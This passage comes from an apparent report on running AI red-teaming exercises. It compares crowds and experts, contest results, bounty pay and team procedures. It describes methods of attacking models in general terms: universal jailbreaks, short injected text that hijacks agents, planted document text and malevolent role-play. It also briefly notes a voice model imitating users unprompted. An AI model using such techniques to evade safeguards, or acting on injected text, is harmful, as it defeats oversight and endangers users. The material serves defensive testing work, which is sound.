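Turnout at the company's own contests fits the claim that the pool is shrinking but does not prove it. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that an earlier competition, held in March and April 2025, drew almost 2,000 people, who made about 1.8 million attempts and succeeded more than 62,000 times. The later contest drew 464 people, but the earlier one ran longer, offered over four times as much prize money, and let participants attack many agents just by chatting with them.

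A ten-day contest run by two other companies, HackerOne and Hack The Box, in September 2025 gives separate evidence that fewer people in a crowd succeed as targets get harder. Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess (2025), in *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls*, report that 504 people registered and 217 took an active part in the 11 challenges. About 98% of the active players solved the introductory task, but only about 34%, or 74 people, solved the last one, which had several layers of defence. Some of the others may have run out of time or interest. But the players had chosen to enter a hacking contest, and a smaller share of a general crowd would probably have got that far.

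Attackers who can beat a strong model also find attacks that often work on other models. After the prompt injection competition, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 selected successful attacks against all the models. The 44 that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44% and 81% of the time on each of the other models. None of the selected attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, worked on Opus. A team that can break only weak models therefore reveals little about a strong one, even if it finds many successful attacks.

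### What a crowd brings

The usual argument for a crowd is variety. *Red Teaming Large Language Models to Identify Novel AI Risks* (Mislove, 2023), written for the White House, describes the first public red teaming of leading companies' models, held in August 2023 at DEF CON, a hacker convention in Las Vegas. Austin Carson of the non-profit SeedAI, one of the organisers, told KQED that people from different backgrounds speak and think critically in different ways. The organisers wanted to add people who might use AI very differently from those who know it intimately. Someone who knows how a product is supposed to work may never think of using it wrongly, so familiarity with the target can hinder a red teamer as well as help.

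The event brought in people whom a company would not have hired. OODA Loop's *Findings from the DEFCON31 AI Village Inaugural Generative AI Red Team Challenge* quotes the organisers' count of 2,244 participants and eight models. The participants included 220 community college students, according to Business Wire's *More Than 2200 Participants Exchange More Than 165000 Messages*, and they held 17,469 conversations in two and a half days. That is about eight conversations each, with an average of nine messages per conversation.

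The format left little room for depth. *Defcon Contest Highlights AI Security* reports that contestants had 50 minutes for 21 tasks, or less than two and a half minutes each for anyone who tried them all. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (2024), a review of such exercises, found that crowdsourced teams short of time typically focused on risks where they could succeed easily, so more complex risks could go completely untested. A later DEF CON contest moved away from this format. Its organisers wanted contestants to find major flaws in a model rather than one-off jailbreaks, according to CSET's *How I Won DEF CON's Generative AI Red-Teaming Challenge*, written by the winner of the grand prize for the best single submission.

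The best argument for using a crowd is the need to test in many languages, because even skilled attackers have to be able to read the model's answers. Singapore AISI's *IMDA's AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2025) describes an exercise that Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) ran in November and December 2024, in which more than 350 people from nine countries looked for biased stereotypes in four models, working in English and regional languages. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Executive Summary* argues that no single party could test across so many languages.

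Campaign Asia's *Nearly 70% of bias incidents in AI LLMs occur in regional languages* gives the best-known result in its title. That share depends on how much of the testing took place in each language, so it does not by itself show that the models were more biased outside English. But an English-only team would have missed most of those conversations. The same article reports that 86.1% of the incidents took only one prompt. To find this kind of failure, the organisers needed people who would recognise a stereotype in their own language, and skill at attacking models mattered little.

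The team changed along with the task in 2026. That year's exercise tested whether applications built on AI would leak data, and had just over 80 participants from 14 Asian countries, according to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026). GovInsider's *Tricking GenAI chatbot with sweet talk* describes the participants as experts, and reports that weaknesses were again more pronounced in regional languages than in English. Extracting protected data requires skill at attacking systems as well as knowledge of a language, and fewer people have both than know the language alone.

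How varied a crowd is depends on who is recruited. *STAR* observes that in earlier studies most red teamers were white, heterosexual and without disabilities, and that most red teaming took place in English. About two-thirds of the 115 Anthropic crowdworkers who answered a survey had at least a college degree, compared with a third of the American population. Variety falls further when a few people make most of the attacks. If 50 of 324 crowdworkers make 80% of the attacks, the results mostly reflect the ideas and habits of those 50.

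### What experts bring

Anthropic's exercise also showed a limitation of using a general crowd. Some crowdworkers asked for instructions for making a bomb or an illegal drug. The researchers lacked the knowledge of weapons or chemistry needed to tell whether the answers were dangerous, and did not know whether the crowdworkers had it. Someone without that knowledge can easily mistake a confident but useless answer for a correct one. Such an attack may therefore need one person to carry it out and another to judge the result.

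The crowd's attacks also had gaps. The models were trained partly on computer code, but the researchers saw no attempts to get them to write malicious programs. The researchers, a few people who knew the model well, also found in informal testing that asking it to play a malevolent character could succeed as an attack. That type of attack did not appear in the crowd's tens of thousands of attempts.

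The instructions may partly explain those gaps, since the researchers kept them open-ended to encourage creativity. They acknowledge that they could have told the crowdworkers that attacks involving code were welcome. A specialist would have needed that hint less, but a specialist hired to look for malicious code may never ask about anything else.

The need for secrecy can rule out a public crowd regardless of its skill, as when a developer wants people to look for dangerous biological knowledge in an unreleased model. On Gray Swan's platform, the public attacks only models with their safeguards in place. For some private work, the company gives participants models without safeguards, and it vets those participants and has them sign non-disclosure agreements.

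None of these exercises gave experts and a crowd the same target, hours and rules, so none of them measures how much expertise raises the discovery rate. Feffer and colleagues list participants' expertise among thirteen ways in which red teaming exercises differ, but their experiment used AI attackers and held expertise fixed while varying the instructions, so it doesn't measure the effect either. The case for using experts against hard targets rests on how sharply the number of crowd participants falls as targets get harder, and on how few people wrote the most widely effective attacks. That case is reasonable, but an organiser who wants to know how much difference expertise makes will have to run a trial.

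### Matching the team to the purpose

A crowd is usually the better choice for training data, provided that the organisers limit how much any one person contributes. Without a limit, a developer that hires 300 people may end up training its model mostly on the habits of 50. Someone with the relevant knowledge should label answers on specialised subjects, even if a layperson wrote the attacks.

When the aim is to find faults to fix, the right team depends on the type of fault. Finding bias and cultural mistakes takes enough people to cover many communities. They need to know the language and the prejudices involved, but most need little practice at attacking. Testing an agent that can move money or change files takes technical skill and familiarity with the application. Microsoft's outside network combines both approaches by bringing in universities, researchers and regional experts. An organiser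 with less money can start with an open round to find promising people, then give them the difficult work. Raw success counts are a poor way to choose these people because they favour whoever made the most attempts. It is better to count each person's distinct findings on a second target that nobody in the group has seen.

A developer deciding whether to release a model needs a small team of people who have already broken targets at least as well defended, with specialists to judge the answers. A large crowd's failure to break a system is less reassuring than the crowd's size suggests. In the prompt injection competition, which offered 13 models and 41 scenarios, participants outside the top 50 averaged 79 attempts each. A developer announcing that 464 people had tried to break its model would be relying on about 50 of them. It should report how many people kept trying, for how long, and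 what they had broken before.

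## Setting pay and prizes

Pay can change both who takes part in a search and what they look for. The best evidence on the size of the effect comes from software. The rewards in Google's main bug bounty had barely changed since 2013 when the company raised them in July 2024. The maximum went from $31,337 to $101,010, while rewards for the least important targets stayed the same. *Incentives and Outcomes in Bug Bounties* (Wang, Banchio and colleagues, 2025) used Google's own records to compare the 18 months before the change with the six months after it. Most of the researchers work at Google.

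They counted confirmed vulnerabilities, since most reports to Google don't lead to a bug, and merged duplicates. They also left out bugs linked to special grants and in-person events. They compared the results with two other Google bounties whose rewards had not gone up, one for abuse of Google's services and one for open-source software. If all three bounties had improved together, something other than pay would have been the likely cause.

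### What Google got for its money

Bugs found through the main bounty rose from about 35 a month to 48, an increase of 37%. The comparison programmes rose by 11%, which could easily be chance. An existing trend can also produce a before-and-after difference, so Wang and colleagues fitted one line to the months before the change and another to the months after it, then measured the jump between the lines in July. The best estimate was 10 extra bugs a month, with a 95% interval from 8 fewer to 28 more. When they left out bugs in Google's cloud products, which got their own bounty in October 2024, the rise in the total disappeared. Higher pay may have produced more bugs overall, but the study does not prove it.

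To measure how strongly people respond to pay, Wang and colleagues calculated an elasticity:

elasticity = percentage change in bugs per month ÷ percentage change in average reward per bug

The average reward rose by 177%, so the elasticity for all bugs was 37 ÷ 177, or about 0.21. At that rate, doubling the average reward would yield about 20% more bugs. Wang and colleagues repeated the calculation for three overlapping groups of valuable bugs. "Severity" describes how damaging the attack is, "high merit" marks reports that reviewers considered exceptional, and "Tier 0" covers the targets where a flaw would have global impact. The Tier 0 figures marked "about" are calculated from other numbers in the paper.

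| Kind of bug | Per month before | Per month after | Change in bugs | Change in average reward | Elasticity (95% interval) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All | 35.4 | 48.3 | 37% | 177% | 0.21 (0.09 to 0.45) |
| High or critical severity | 9.9 | 15.3 | 55% | 230% | 0.24 (0.08 to 0.58) |
| High merit | 1.5 | 4.7 | 211% | 157% | 1.34 (0.36 to 5.39) |
| Tier 0 | about 0.3 | about 3.3 | about 900% | about 125% | 7.24 (2.20 to 32.44) |

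The Tier 0 result is striking, but it rests on about 6 bugs before the change and 20 after it, so the interval is wide. Google also redrew the categories in its reward table in July 2024, so some of the jump could come from labelling. Even so, Tier 0 had the strongest result in the stricter test, with an estimated jump of 2.3 bugs a month and a p-value of 0.028. Severe bugs responded to pay hardly more than bugs in general, so the claim that higher pay brings better bugs is true for some definitions of "better" but doubtful for others, such as severity.

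Some of the gain at the top came from the middle tier, Tier 2, which covers ordinary Google applications. Its share fell from about 29% of all bugs to about 14%. Wang and colleagues interpret this as people moving their effort towards better-paid targets.

Google's monthly bill, estimated by multiplying bugs by average reward, rose from about $53,000 before the change to $202,000 after it. If higher pay caused the whole rise in bugs, Google spent roughly $11,500 for each extra bug, because it also paid more for many bugs it would have received anyway. An organiser with a limited budget should therefore raise rewards only for the failures it most wants to hear about.

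Google's total kept growing in 2025, but Tier 0 and high-merit bugs tapered off later in the year. Hunters may have already found the easier ones. The cause is uncertain because other companies raised their own rewards that year and AI tools for bug hunting spread.

### Who found the extra bugs

Much of the increase in valuable bugs came from veterans, who had submitted reports before the rewards went up. Their contribution of Tier 0 and high-merit bugs rose significantly, which suggests they had always been able to find such bugs but had not thought it worth the effort.

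The number of newcomers each month stayed about the same, but a small group of those who joined after the change were far more productive in their first six months than earlier newcomers had been. Most of this group did not come from Google's other bounties. They may have moved from other companies' programmes, or have been the same sort of people as before but working harder, and the records don't show which.

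Wang and colleagues suggest that there are two kinds of bug hunter. Professionals treat the work as a major source of income and go where it pays. Incidental hunters come across a flaw while using a product, or search as a hobby, and need only enough money to make a report worth writing. If most participants are incidental, a large pay rise changes the behaviour of only a few people. In two large AI red teaming exercises, about 50 participants made 80% or more of the attempts, so attracting a few people may be enough.

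### Earlier estimates and other motives

Money seems to matter much less in an earlier study, *Hacking for good*. Sridhar and Ng (2021) analysed more than 3,800 monthly records from bounties on the platform HackerOne between 2014 and 2020. They estimated an elasticity of 0.1 to 0.2, which means that a typical programme receiving four valid reports a month could expect about half a report more if it doubled its bounties. They concluded that hackers are "largely motivated by non-monetary factors".

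This is close to the 0.21 that Wang and colleagues found for the total number of bugs. The main difference is that Sridhar and Ng had no measure of severity, so they could not see whether higher pay changed the kind of bug people reported. They think this also made their estimate too low. In a month when hunters find a few serious bugs and little else, the average reward is high and the count is low, which makes high pay look ineffective. HackerOne's programme managers told them that beginners cared least about pay and the best hackers cared more, much as the Google data later suggested.

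Ng worked for HackerOne, which had an interest in the conclusion that companies with little money can still benefit from a bounty. That conclusion is plausible for ordinary bugs, but it is poor guidance for attracting the few people who can break a well-defended target.

Hunters rank their motives differently when asked directly. In *Bug Hunters' Perspectives on the Challenges and Benefits of the Bug Bounty* (2023), Akgul, Eghtesad and colleagues had 56 hunters list what mattered to them, then asked 159 to rate the resulting 54 factors. Among the benefits of bug hunting, money ranked first, learning second and enjoyment third. Reputation ranked above only merchandise and other non-cash rewards.

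Hunters rated money only slightly above learning. Akgul and colleagues scored each factor so that the chance of a hunter rating one factor above another equals the first factor's score divided by the sum of both scores. Money scored 0.191 and learning 0.170, so a hunter would rate money above learning only about 53% of the time. Non-cash rewards scored 0.013, so a hunter would rate money above them about 94% of the time.

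This is consistent with a low elasticity, because a hunter can care about money more than anything else and still be unable to find twice as many bugs for twice the pay. The survey's respondents were also mostly part-timers. More than half of all respondents worked on bounties for under ten hours a week, and most of those who gave their income earned less than $30,000 a year from bounties.

In interviews with 24 hunters, Akgul and colleagues also found that people look at different parts of the same reward table. Three who specialised in serious bugs cared about the top rewards. Three others looked at the payments for low- and medium-severity bugs because they did not expect to find anything critical. One looked for programmes that paid nothing, since bugs there were easier to find. A top prize of $100,000 therefore matters little to many hunters.

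Some of what bug hunters want costs an organiser little. When choosing a programme, they ranked its scope (which systems and kinds of bug it accepts) above the reward. Their main complaints were slow replies and disputes over grading. They also valued a promise that the company would not sue anyone who followed the rules. An AI developer that takes two months to answer a report is likely to lose good people even if it offers large prizes.

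### What each payment rule rewards

The rule for payment matters as well as the amount, as the two invented teams from the section on measurement show. Each team worked for 50 hours. Team A had 100 successes, which came to 5 distinct findings, 3 of them critical. Team B had 10 successes, which came to 8 distinct findings, 1 of them critical. Each of the rules below would cost the organiser between $5,500 and $6,000 in total, assuming that the teams' findings did not overlap.

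| Payment rule | Team A | Team B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| $60 an hour | $3,000 | $3,000 |
| $50 per success | $5,000 | $500 |
| $450 per distinct finding | $2,250 | $3,600 |
| $1,000 per critical finding, $200 per other finding | $3,400 | $2,400 |
| $6,000 for the first success | $6,000 | $0 |

Red teamers will notice what earns them the most money. If Team B were paid per success, its members would earn more by reusing one trick, as Anthropic's crowdworkers did with their insult template, than by continuing to explore. Paying per success is tolerable for collecting training data if the organiser limits the number of variants of the same trick, but it is a bad way to find faults.

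Paying per distinct finding removes the reward for repetition but puts more risk on the red teamer. In most bug bounties, only the first person to report a flaw gets paid. Sridhar and Ng point out that the longer a company takes to repair a flaw, the more likely someone else is to spend days finding it again without being paid. The problem could be worse in AI, because a jailbreak may keep working long after the first report. Telling participants which weaknesses have already been reported helps, if the organiser can trust them with the information.

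Hourly pay is the best protection against that risk. It suits work that someone has to do whether or not it turns up failures, such as testing a model in twelve languages. It also gives people a reason to keep testing a target that is very hard to break. People paid only for findings have good reason to leave such a target early, which makes it look safer than it is. But people paid by the hour can fill their time with easy, unpromising attempts, so the organiser has to choose them carefully and review what they tried.

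Combining pay rules can work better than using any one alone. Sridhar and Ng describe a Google scheme that paid established hackers a retainer for taking part regularly and added bonuses for results. A leading hacker on HackerOne told them that the model appealed to him, and other companies were adopting it. When red teaming informs a release decision, a retainer keeps skilled people searching after weeks of refusals, and the bonus gives them a reason to put effort into the search.

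### Paying for the shortest attack

A prize for the best entry needs a definition of "best", and contestants will aim for that definition. Nasr and colleagues ran a human contest with roughly $20,000 in prizes that defined the best attack as the shortest one that worked. Contestants wrote text to hijack an AI agent in 40 challenges, and between them they beat every challenge. A working attack earned 5,000 points minus its length in tokens, the word fragments that a model reads. The top seven scorers shared $14,600, of which the winner got $8,000. The shortest working attack on each challenge also earned $200, which a rival could take by finding a shorter one.

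Nasr and colleagues wanted the penalty for length to encourage innovation and produce more and better data. It gave people a reason to keep working after their first success, which a prize just for breaking the challenge would not have done. Shorter attacks are also easier to study because they contain less text that doesn't affect the result.

But the rules gave no points for a second, unrelated attack on the same challenge. Suppose a contestant has a working attack of 200 tokens, which scores 4,800 points. Cutting it to 100 tokens adds 100 points, while finding a different attack of 200 tokens adds none. Beating another challenge adds nearly 5,000. The scoring therefore encouraged people to beat many challenges and then shorten their attacks, and it discouraged long attacks that build up an elaborate false context. This is reasonable if the aim is to show that defences can fail. A developer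 who wants a list of separate weaknesses should offer a prize for each new method, even a clumsy one.

### Bounties at AI laboratories

AI labs have mostly offered large rewards for rare and difficult results. Anthropic invited outsiders to attack a prototype of its Constitutional Classifiers, which filter a model's inputs and outputs, and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that would get detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying, and nobody succeeded.

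In February 2025 Anthropic opened a later version to the public for a week, with eight questions about chemical weapons. There was no prize until the third day, when the company offered $10,000 to the first person to get past all eight and $20,000 to the first to do so with a universal jailbreak. Nobody succeeded in the first five days, but four entrants got past all eight on the sixth and seventh days, one of them with a method that Anthropic judged universal.

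The timing suggests that the prize helped, but by then the contestants had also spent five days learning how the system behaved. The company reported only the total hours worked, which isn't enough to separate the two effects. The contrast with the earlier bounty doesn't show that a larger prize brings success either, because the two exercises tested different systems. The earlier one used a prototype that refused so many harmless requests that it was impractical to use.

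Anthropic paid the four successful entrants a total of $55,000, including awards for two who had not qualified for either advertised prize. The 339 participants together spent about 3,700 hours, so the company paid about $15 per hour of red teaming, a quarter of the hourly rate in the invented example. Nearly all of the participants got nothing. An organiser can get a lot of cheap effort this way if the puzzle is interesting and people believe they might win, but it is less clear that they would come back for a fifth or sixth contest on the same terms.

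Anthropic later limited who could take part. By May 2025 it had started an invitation-only bounty, open to applications, on the version of the classifiers that protected its new model, Claude Opus 4, as Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* describes. The company also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks for biological threats that people had found on social media and public forums, not just ones they had devised.

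OpenAI increased its rewards for security flaws in November 2026. These rewards are for vulnerabilities in its products, so they don't show what a jailbreak would earn. The highest possible payment is now $172,000 (Pogorelec, 2026, *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses*). Schock (2026), in *OpenAI zahlt Sicherheitsforschern deutlich mehr*, breaks down the figure. A critical flaw in a core product such as ChatGPT earns up to $30,000, and an exceptional one up to $100,000. The rest of the maximum comes from bonuses for good reports, loyalty and taking part in temporary campaigns on new features. OpenAI also paid the difference to anyone who had reported a flaw in the previous 30 days, which prevented a grievance that the sudden increase would otherwise have caused.

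This is close to what the Google study's results would support, with most of the money at the top and some set aside to keep productive people. The campaigns also direct attention to code that few outsiders have searched, where an hour's work is more likely to pay. Gray Swan's October 2026 contest similarly released new scenarios each week, and it offered $300,000 in prizes, with money from Anthropic, Meta, Google DeepMind and Reflection AI, as Kahn reports. Top performers could also be invited to do paid testing work, which should appeal to people who want a career as well as a prize.

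### When reports become cheap to write

Besides paying rewards, anyone who runs a bounty has to spend time checking reports that turn out to be wrong, and AI has greatly increased that time. A person gains by sending a report whenever the reward, multiplied by the chance that the report is valid, exceeds the cost of writing it. If the reward is $500 and a report takes $100 worth of work to write, it is worth sending only when the chance that it is valid is above 20%. If an AI model can write the report for $1, any chance above 0.2% is enough.

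The organiser's costs do not fall in the same way. If checking a report costs $120 and one in five is valid, checking adds $600 to the cost of each valid report. If one in fifty is valid, it adds $6,000, which is far more than the reward. Raising the reward makes this worse, because people then find it worthwhile to send reports that are even less likely to be valid.

The software project curl, whose volunteers maintain a data-transfer tool used in a vast number of products, reached that point in January 2026. Daniel Stenberg wrote in *The end of the curl bug-bounty* (2026) that the bounty had run since April 2019 and that closing it was "an attempt to reduce the terror reporting". The developers blamed the payments for encouraging abuse. From February 2026 they accepted reports through GitHub and paid nothing for them, according to TechRadar's *Curl will stop bug bounties program due to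 avalanche of AI slop*.

Developers still had reports to deal with after the rewards ended. Stenberg later wrote that complaints about "AI slop" had given way to a "high quality chaos" that began around March 2026. Better models had probably made the reports more accurate, but accurate reports also take up developers' time because someone has to fix the flaws, and filtering out bad reports doesn't reduce that work.

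In the spring, HackerOne paused the Internet Bug Bounty, a donation-funded scheme that rewarded people for finding flaws in open-source software. Privacy Guides' *HackerOne Pauses Internet Bug Bounty* (2026) reports that it did so because AI had sped up reporting beyond the recipients' ability to sort and fix what arrived, and adds that Google had stopped accepting AI reports in March. The pause left Node.js, a widely used system for running web software, with no money for rewards. Node.js' *Discontinuing security bug bounties* explains that the project is run by volunteers and has no budget of its own for rewards, though it still accepts reports.

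These closures happened in the same year that OpenAI raised its rewards. A rich company can pay people to read reports, and may want to know about every serious flaw. Volunteers have to read reports in time they would otherwise spend on the software. Before deciding on prizes, an organiser of AI red teaming should therefore budget for checking submissions, and expect their number to grow.

Inviting participants is the simplest way to limit invalid reports. On HackerOne, according to Sridhar and Ng, public programmes drew 3.5 times as many hackers as private ones but about ten times as many invalid reports. A compromise is to let anyone submit one or two reports and allow more only after one proves valid. Bonuses for clear, reproducible reports also help, because they reward submitters for doing part of the checking.

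When a program can check submissions, an AI contest can process a thousand hopeless attempts for little more than the cost of computing time. Nasr and colleagues' contest software tested automatically whether the agent had been hijacked, and human judges looked only at appeals. Anthropic's public demonstration used an AI grader, which refused to grade about 1% of submissions, and users mostly ran it again. Hopeless attempts become expensive when only a chemist or a native speaker can recognise the failure, so in those cases the organiser should pay for fewer submissions and ask more of each.

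## Instructing red teamers and dividing the work

Two teams with the same skill and pay can get very different results, depending on their leader's instructions about what to attack and when to give up. The most direct evidence comes from a software trial with twelve people from US Cyber Command, described in *The Industrial Age of Hacking* (Nosco, Ziegler and colleagues, 2020).

### Depth-first and breadth-first search

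Hackers tend to pick one piece of software and study it for a long time before they have any sign that it contains bugs. Nosco and colleagues call this depth-first search and think it wastes people's time. A team soon finishes the easy jobs on a single program, which leaves beginners with little to do, while experts may spend the first days idle or doing work a beginner could have done.

In breadth-first search, the team starts with a long list of programs. A beginner does the minimum needed to start a fuzzer on one program, leaves it running and moves on to the next. If setup seems likely to take too long, the beginner writes down what they learned and passes the program to someone more skilled.

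Nosco and colleagues divide hackers into three levels. An *apprentice* can run existing tools, mainly fuzzers, but has little experience modifying software. A *journeyman* can change a program so that the tools work on it, for instance by removing a check that rejects random input. A *master* can also adapt tools or build new ones. Journeymen start from the apprentices' notes, and masters start from everyone's. Masters should receive only programs that are exceptionally important or that clearly misbehave in ways nobody else has managed to exploit.

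The trial took place in November 2019. More than half of the applicants had under a year of hacking experience. After a day of training and testing, two teams of six, matched on experience, spent four days using one strategy and four using the other. Everyone attacked a four-year-old version of OpenWrt, open-source software for routers. During depth-first search, each team had two programs to attack, which were obvious targets because they accept network connections by default. During breadth-first search, people chose from about 1,000 others, and the leaders urged them to pick tasks they could finish in two hours.

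The teams mainly produced harnesses, which are pieces of code that feed a fuzzer's inputs into part of a program. Because fuzzing is partly random, the researchers ran every harness three times, for 24 hours each. An automatic rule merged duplicate bugs.

| Team and week | Strategy | Harnesses built | Bugs found in each of the three runs |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, first week | Depth-first | 8 | 3, 2, 3 |
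| A, second week | Breadth-first | 42 | 31, 23, 40 |
| B, first week | Breadth-first | 61 | 42, 49, 40 |
| B, second week | Depth-first | 12 | 4, 4, 4 |

Both teams found about eleven times as many bugs with breadth-first search as with depth-first search. They built about five times as many harnesses, and each harness found roughly twice as many bugs. Breadth-first search also revealed several bugs that let a program write outside its proper area of memory, a dangerous kind that neither team found with depth-first search. Practice can't explain the gap, because Team B did its best work in the first week.

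### What so small a trial can support

Nosco and colleagues set a threshold of 0.020 for statistical significance. The comparisons within each team and between the teams in the first week gave p-values from 0.032 to 0.038. With three fuzzing runs on each side, these comparisons could not have passed the threshold however large the gap. The combined data gave 0.002. Recalculating from the table gives the same combined and within-team values if every fuzzing run counts as a separate observation. But the three runs reused the same harnesses, built by the same people. The 0.002 therefore rules out chance variation between fuzzing runs but is weak evidence of how another two teams would do. An elevenfold difference that appeared in both teams is better evidence than any of these p-values.

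A more serious difficulty is that the depth-first strategy had two programs to search and the other had a thousand. Nosco and colleagues accept that there were more bugs to find in the thousand, but reply that real systems also contain many programs, and committing to one is not the easiest way to find a bug. That answer is fair for someone who wants any way into a router, but not for someone who has to know whether one particular program is safe. Four days is also short for depth-first work. A Google team that used the strategy on Apple's Safari browser found 26 bugs over a year.

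The trial tested breadth-first search as a package, so nobody can tell how much of the gain came from the wider choice, from giving up early, or from the notes and handovers. The team leaders were also investigators on the study and had devised breadth-first search because they were dissatisfied with the alternative.

In hourly surveys, people reported less frustration and doubt during breadth-first search. All twelve said it was easier to start and easier for a novice to contribute to, although they felt less like part of a team. They also felt better prepared for the work after the experiment than before it, but everyone had used both strategies by then, so the improvement can't be attributed to either one. Their skill test scores gave a p-value of 0.02024, just above the significance threshold, so it is unclear whether they had become more skilled or only more confident.

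### A breadth-first procedure for AI models

The procedure below is an inference from the software trial. Nosco and colleagues did not test it on AI models.

1. The leader lists many scenarios, each a specific failure in a specific setting, such as getting a travel company's assistant to reveal another customer's booking. The leader then ranks them. Nosco and colleagues score a target as (likelihood of success × value) − (time × skill required). Ranking matters, because the people in their trial mostly worked down an unsorted list from the top.
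2. An apprentice takes the top scenario and spends a fixed time on it, perhaps an hour. They try techniques the team already knows, and start an automated attack if one is available.
3. When the time is up, the apprentice stops and writes a note covering what they tried, what came closest to working and why they think the rest failed. They attach the transcripts.
4. The apprentice marks the scenario as broken, unpromising or worth passing up. A partial answer, or a refusal that comes and goes, is a good reason to pass it up.
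5. A journeyman reads the note and changes the approach, perhaps by using a much longer conversation or by planting text in a document that the model will read.
6. A specialist takes the scenarios that are still unbroken and either matter a great deal or have shown signs of weakness. This may require a new tool, or a chemist to judge the answers.
7. At the end of each day, the leader merges duplicates, tells everyone which techniques worked and ranks the list again.

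The gain may well be smaller than in the software trial. Bugs in different programs are largely separate, but scenarios for one model all test the same training and safeguards. In the prompt injection competition described earlier, one group of nearly identical attacks worked in 21 scenarios. A breadth-first team could break fifty scenarios and end up with only one distinct finding. Apprentices also have a harder job than in software, because a near miss in a conversation is harder to recognize than a crash.

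Time limits may also do more harm when the target is well defended. Sixteen people who spend two hours each have the same chance as one person who spends 32 if every hour is equally likely to bring success, but they may find nothing if success depends on what someone learned in the first 30 hours. Red teamers reported that a serious vulnerability in one of Anthropic's well-defended systems took an average of 33 hours to find, and people who work on a problem that long are probably learning as they go. Breadth-first search therefore looks best for a new product with many untested uses. Against a target that has survived several rounds of attack, most of the hours should go to specialists who work on a few scenarios using notes from the earlier rounds.

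### Open briefs and assigned topics

An organiser also has to decide how closely to direct each attempt. Anthropic's 2022 crowdworkers were asked to make the AI behave badly and could choose how. In *STAR*, a program assembled each instruction from up to five parts: the rule to break, how aggressively to push, the kind of use to imitate (such as looking something up), a topic, and sometimes a demographic group to target. The red teamer chose the topic, and the program set the other parts at random.

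The *STAR* researchers compared the topics covered in their own exercise, Anthropic's and the 2023 DEF CON event, using up to 4,000 conversations from each. They also included conversations that ordinary users had flagged because a model behaved badly. They used software to map the conversations by similarity, then divided the map into 20 clusters. Anthropic's crowdworkers had concentrated on crime, malicious requests and explicit stories, and the DEF CON contestants on personal data, passwords and how the models were trained. The *STAR* conversations were mostly about gender, race and medicine, which the red teamers had been instructed to cover. The researchers concluded that open-ended instructions do not give broader coverage than highly structured ones.

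Their cluster counts show that structure did not broaden coverage either. The three largest clusters held 56% of the *STAR* sample, 52% of Anthropic's and 43% of DEF CON's. The structure did put the attempts where the organisers wanted them. Even this comparison is loose, because the exercises tested different models and nobody assigned people to one kind of brief or the other.

Controlling the topics helps an organiser compare them. The random combinations in *STAR* produced enough conversations about each pairing of race and gender to show that the model was more likely to produce stereotypes about women of colour than about white men. Testing race and gender separately would have missed this. With an open brief, this comparison would have depended on enough people happening to choose each pairing.

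All three exercises seem to have missed topics that were common in the flagged conversations. About 30% of the flagged conversations were in a cluster about advice and recommendations, which held less than 2% of each red teaming sample. Another 13% were in a cluster about software and images, which had eleven conversations from DEF CON, one from Anthropic and none from *STAR*. Part of the reason is that *STAR*'s red teamers could not upload files. But organisers can only assign topics they have thought of, and people with an open brief choose the topics they first associate with misbehaviour.

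OpenAI gives red teamers open-ended instructions when it wants to learn about new risks, and sets topics and types of attacker in advance for more structured tests, according to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024). Open-ended work on the image generator DALL-E 3 exposed gaps in its handling of self-harm and of images likely to mislead. OpenAI then based automated tests on the red teamers' prompts. In another exercise, red teamers found that a voice model sometimes imitated the user's voice without being asked. Someone drawing up a list of topics could easily have left this out. Ahmad and colleagues chose these examples to illustrate the value of red teaming, and don't report how many hours of open exploration produced nothing.

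Software testers have compared scripted and free work more directly. Elder, Zahan and colleagues (2022), in *Do I really need all this work to find vulnerabilities?*, applied four techniques to a medical records system with almost four million lines of code. In one, people wrote test cases from a security standard and then ran them. In another, they explored the system as they saw fit. Exploration found more severe vulnerabilities, but each technique found some that the others missed. In *Structuring a Comprehensive Software Security Course* (2021), students found an average of 2.38 vulnerabilities an hour by exploring, more than with scripted tests. However, exploration was their last assignment, so they could draw on what they had learned during the course.

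Free exploration also covers requirements poorly and often leaves developers without the steps to reproduce a defect, according to *Exploratory Testing* (2017), which is based on focus groups with practitioners. Notes like those in the breadth-first procedure would supply the missing steps but wouldn't improve coverage of requirements.

### Wording the instructions

In the newest trial of instructions, Feffer and colleagues varied only the wording, but used an AI model as the attacker. They rewrote five real briefs to name a harm at three levels of detail. For physical harm, these were the general category, loss of life, and instructions for making a particular poison. Across all harms, attacks succeeded 18.3% of the time with the broadest wording, 16.1% with the middle level and 17.3% with the most specific. The best level depended on the harm. The most specific wording did best for psychological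 harm and worst for physical harm, where naming something notorious seems to have triggered refusals in at least one well-guarded target.

Briefs that contained examples succeeded 21.7% of the time, compared with 14.4% for those without. Briefs that defined the harm succeeded 15.1% of the time, compared with 18.7% for those that didn't. With only five original briefs, other differences between them could explain either result. Feffer and colleagues suggest that a definition may trigger a safety refusal. If they mean a refusal by the attacking model, human red teamers would not react that way, so organisers should keep their definitions, which the judges need anyway. Examples probably help beginners, but they may also lead everyone to try the same thing. The study did not check how many of the successes were distinct.

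Organisers can also assign red teamers a point of view. *PersonaTeaming* (2025) gave an automated attacker personas, such as an expert in political strategy or a stay-at-home mother. This raised both the success rate and the variety of prompts, although some personas were stereotypes. In *PersonaTeaming* (2026), eleven people used a tool that rewrote their prompts from a persona's viewpoint. One person wrote four personas, made nine further edits to the prompts and succeeded four times, while the person who wrote the most personas made only three edits and never succeeded. The sample is too small to be conclusive, but the result fits the common experience that most of the work in red teaming is revising attacks.

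It therefore makes sense to start a crowd with a short open round, add what it finds to the list of topics, and assign topics from that list for most of the remaining hours. Experts need more freedom. *STAR* warns that detailed instructions may stop experts from using what they know, and suggests giving them assignments only as starting points.

### Exposure to disturbing material

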